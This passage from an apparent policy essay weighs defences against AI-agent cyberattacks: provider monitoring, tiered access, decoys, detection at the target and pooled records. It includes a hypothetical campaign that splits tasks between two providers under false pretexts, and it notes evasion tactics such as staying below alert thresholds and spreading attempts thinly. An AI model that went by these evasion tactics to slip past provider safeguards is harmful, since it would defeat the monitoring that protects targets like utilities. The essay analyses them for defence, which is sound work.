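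Other customers may not know that a company is watching them more closely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company refuses more requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and that its monitoring systems look at more context for those accounts. The document does not explain how an account gets that label. A security researcher who avoids the identity check could be watched more closely without learning why.

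### Detection at the target and better-secured software

An organisation under attack can see what an agent does to its systems, whichever model the agent uses. At the water utility in Monterrey, for example, many failed password attempts would have been a warning sign even without records from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Small improvements in detection add up because an intruder has to take many steps. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and the defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the intruder gets through unnoticed about 36 percent of the time:

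0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

If the defenders notice each step 10 percent of the time, that falls to about 12 percent:

0.90<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12

An agent that imitates an administrator well may fool the defenders at every step, so in practice the chances of detecting it at each step are not independent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that agents can stay just below the level of activity that triggers an alert. Many organisations already receive more alerts than their staff can read. AI can help, and in one exercise a partly automated assistant cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts that people had to review. In factories and utilities, blocking suspicious traffic can also interrupt a physical process.

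Detection by the targeted organisation still involves personal data. An employer's security logs may show which websites its staff visit, and a hospital's logs may show who opened a patient's file. But the organisation already holds these records and needs many of them to run its systems. It does not have to collect the conversations of people who have never dealt with it.

Fixing software requires even less personal data. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder extra powers. Once users install a fix, attackers can't use that flaw against them, even with a private model. But AI also helps attackers find flaws, and small organisations are often slow to install updates.

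Both companies are funding some of this work. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with water utilities, local governments and community banks among its priorities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Organisations also need basic protections such as a second login step, because this funding will not stop a thief who has a valid password.

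### A campaign split between two providers and a private model

Suppose an attacker wants a water company's customer records. A model on the attacker's own computer plans the job. On Monday it has an agent at one AI provider, North, scan the company's network, supposedly to list its equipment. On Tuesday it has an agent at another provider, South, try a list of passwords, supposedly for a security audit, and one password works. The attacker's model logs in on Wednesday and copies the records on Thursday.

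| Measure | What it could catch or stop | When | Whose data it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys on the company's network | Either provider's agent or the private model | From Monday, if one of them touches a decoy | Whoever touches the decoy |
| Public alert | The accounts at North and South, and later attacks of the same kind | Probably after Thursday | Each provider's customers, in separate searches |
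| Tiered access | The password test, if South's safeguards see through the story | Tuesday | Applicants' identities; South screens all requests |
| Detection by the water company | The scan, the failed passwords or the large download | Monday to Thursday | The company's staff and customers |
| A second login step | The login with the stolen password | Wednesday | Staff login details |
| Pooling North's and South's records | Two agents with the same target | Tuesday | All customers of both providers |

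Pooled records have the advantage that they could connect the two accounts before the break-in. But the water company's logs contain both the scan and the failed passwords, because the parts of the attack come together at the target. If the company notices them in time, it can report them to North and South, and each can look for the account responsible. The logs would also show the private model's login on Wednesday, which neither provider can see.

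### Attacks that these measures would miss

The main objection is that the water company may notice nothing until its records are gone. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite Palo Alto Networks' finding that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 stole data four times as quickly as a year earlier. If a theft is over in an afternoon, an alert sent afterward can protect only later targets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want decoys and alerts to supplement a signal exchange.

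An attacker can also spread a campaign so widely that each target sees almost nothing. If agents try one password at each of 500 companies, every company records a single failed login. Decoys could help here. If one in a hundred of the systems that the agents choose from is a decoy, and they choose at random, they have a 99 percent chance of hitting at least one:

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.99

If only one in a thousand is a decoy, the chance falls to about 39 percent. An attacker who has picked a single company in advance may never meet a decoy unless that company has installed one.

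A victim's logs don't capture every part of a campaign. An attacker might use one provider's agent to write the malware and another's to sort the stolen files, and neither conversation would appear in those logs. A good alert could help both providers find the accounts afterwards, but they could connect the accounts before an alert only by comparing their records.

The objection is strongest for biological weapons. Someone who asks several AI companies for pieces of a dangerous laboratory method need not break into a network, so there may be no decoy to touch and no victim's log to search. Tiered access could block the riskiest questions, but harmless-looking ones would pass. The AI companies might then be the only ones with a record of the plan before someone tries to carry it out, which gives them a better reason to compare records than most hacking does.
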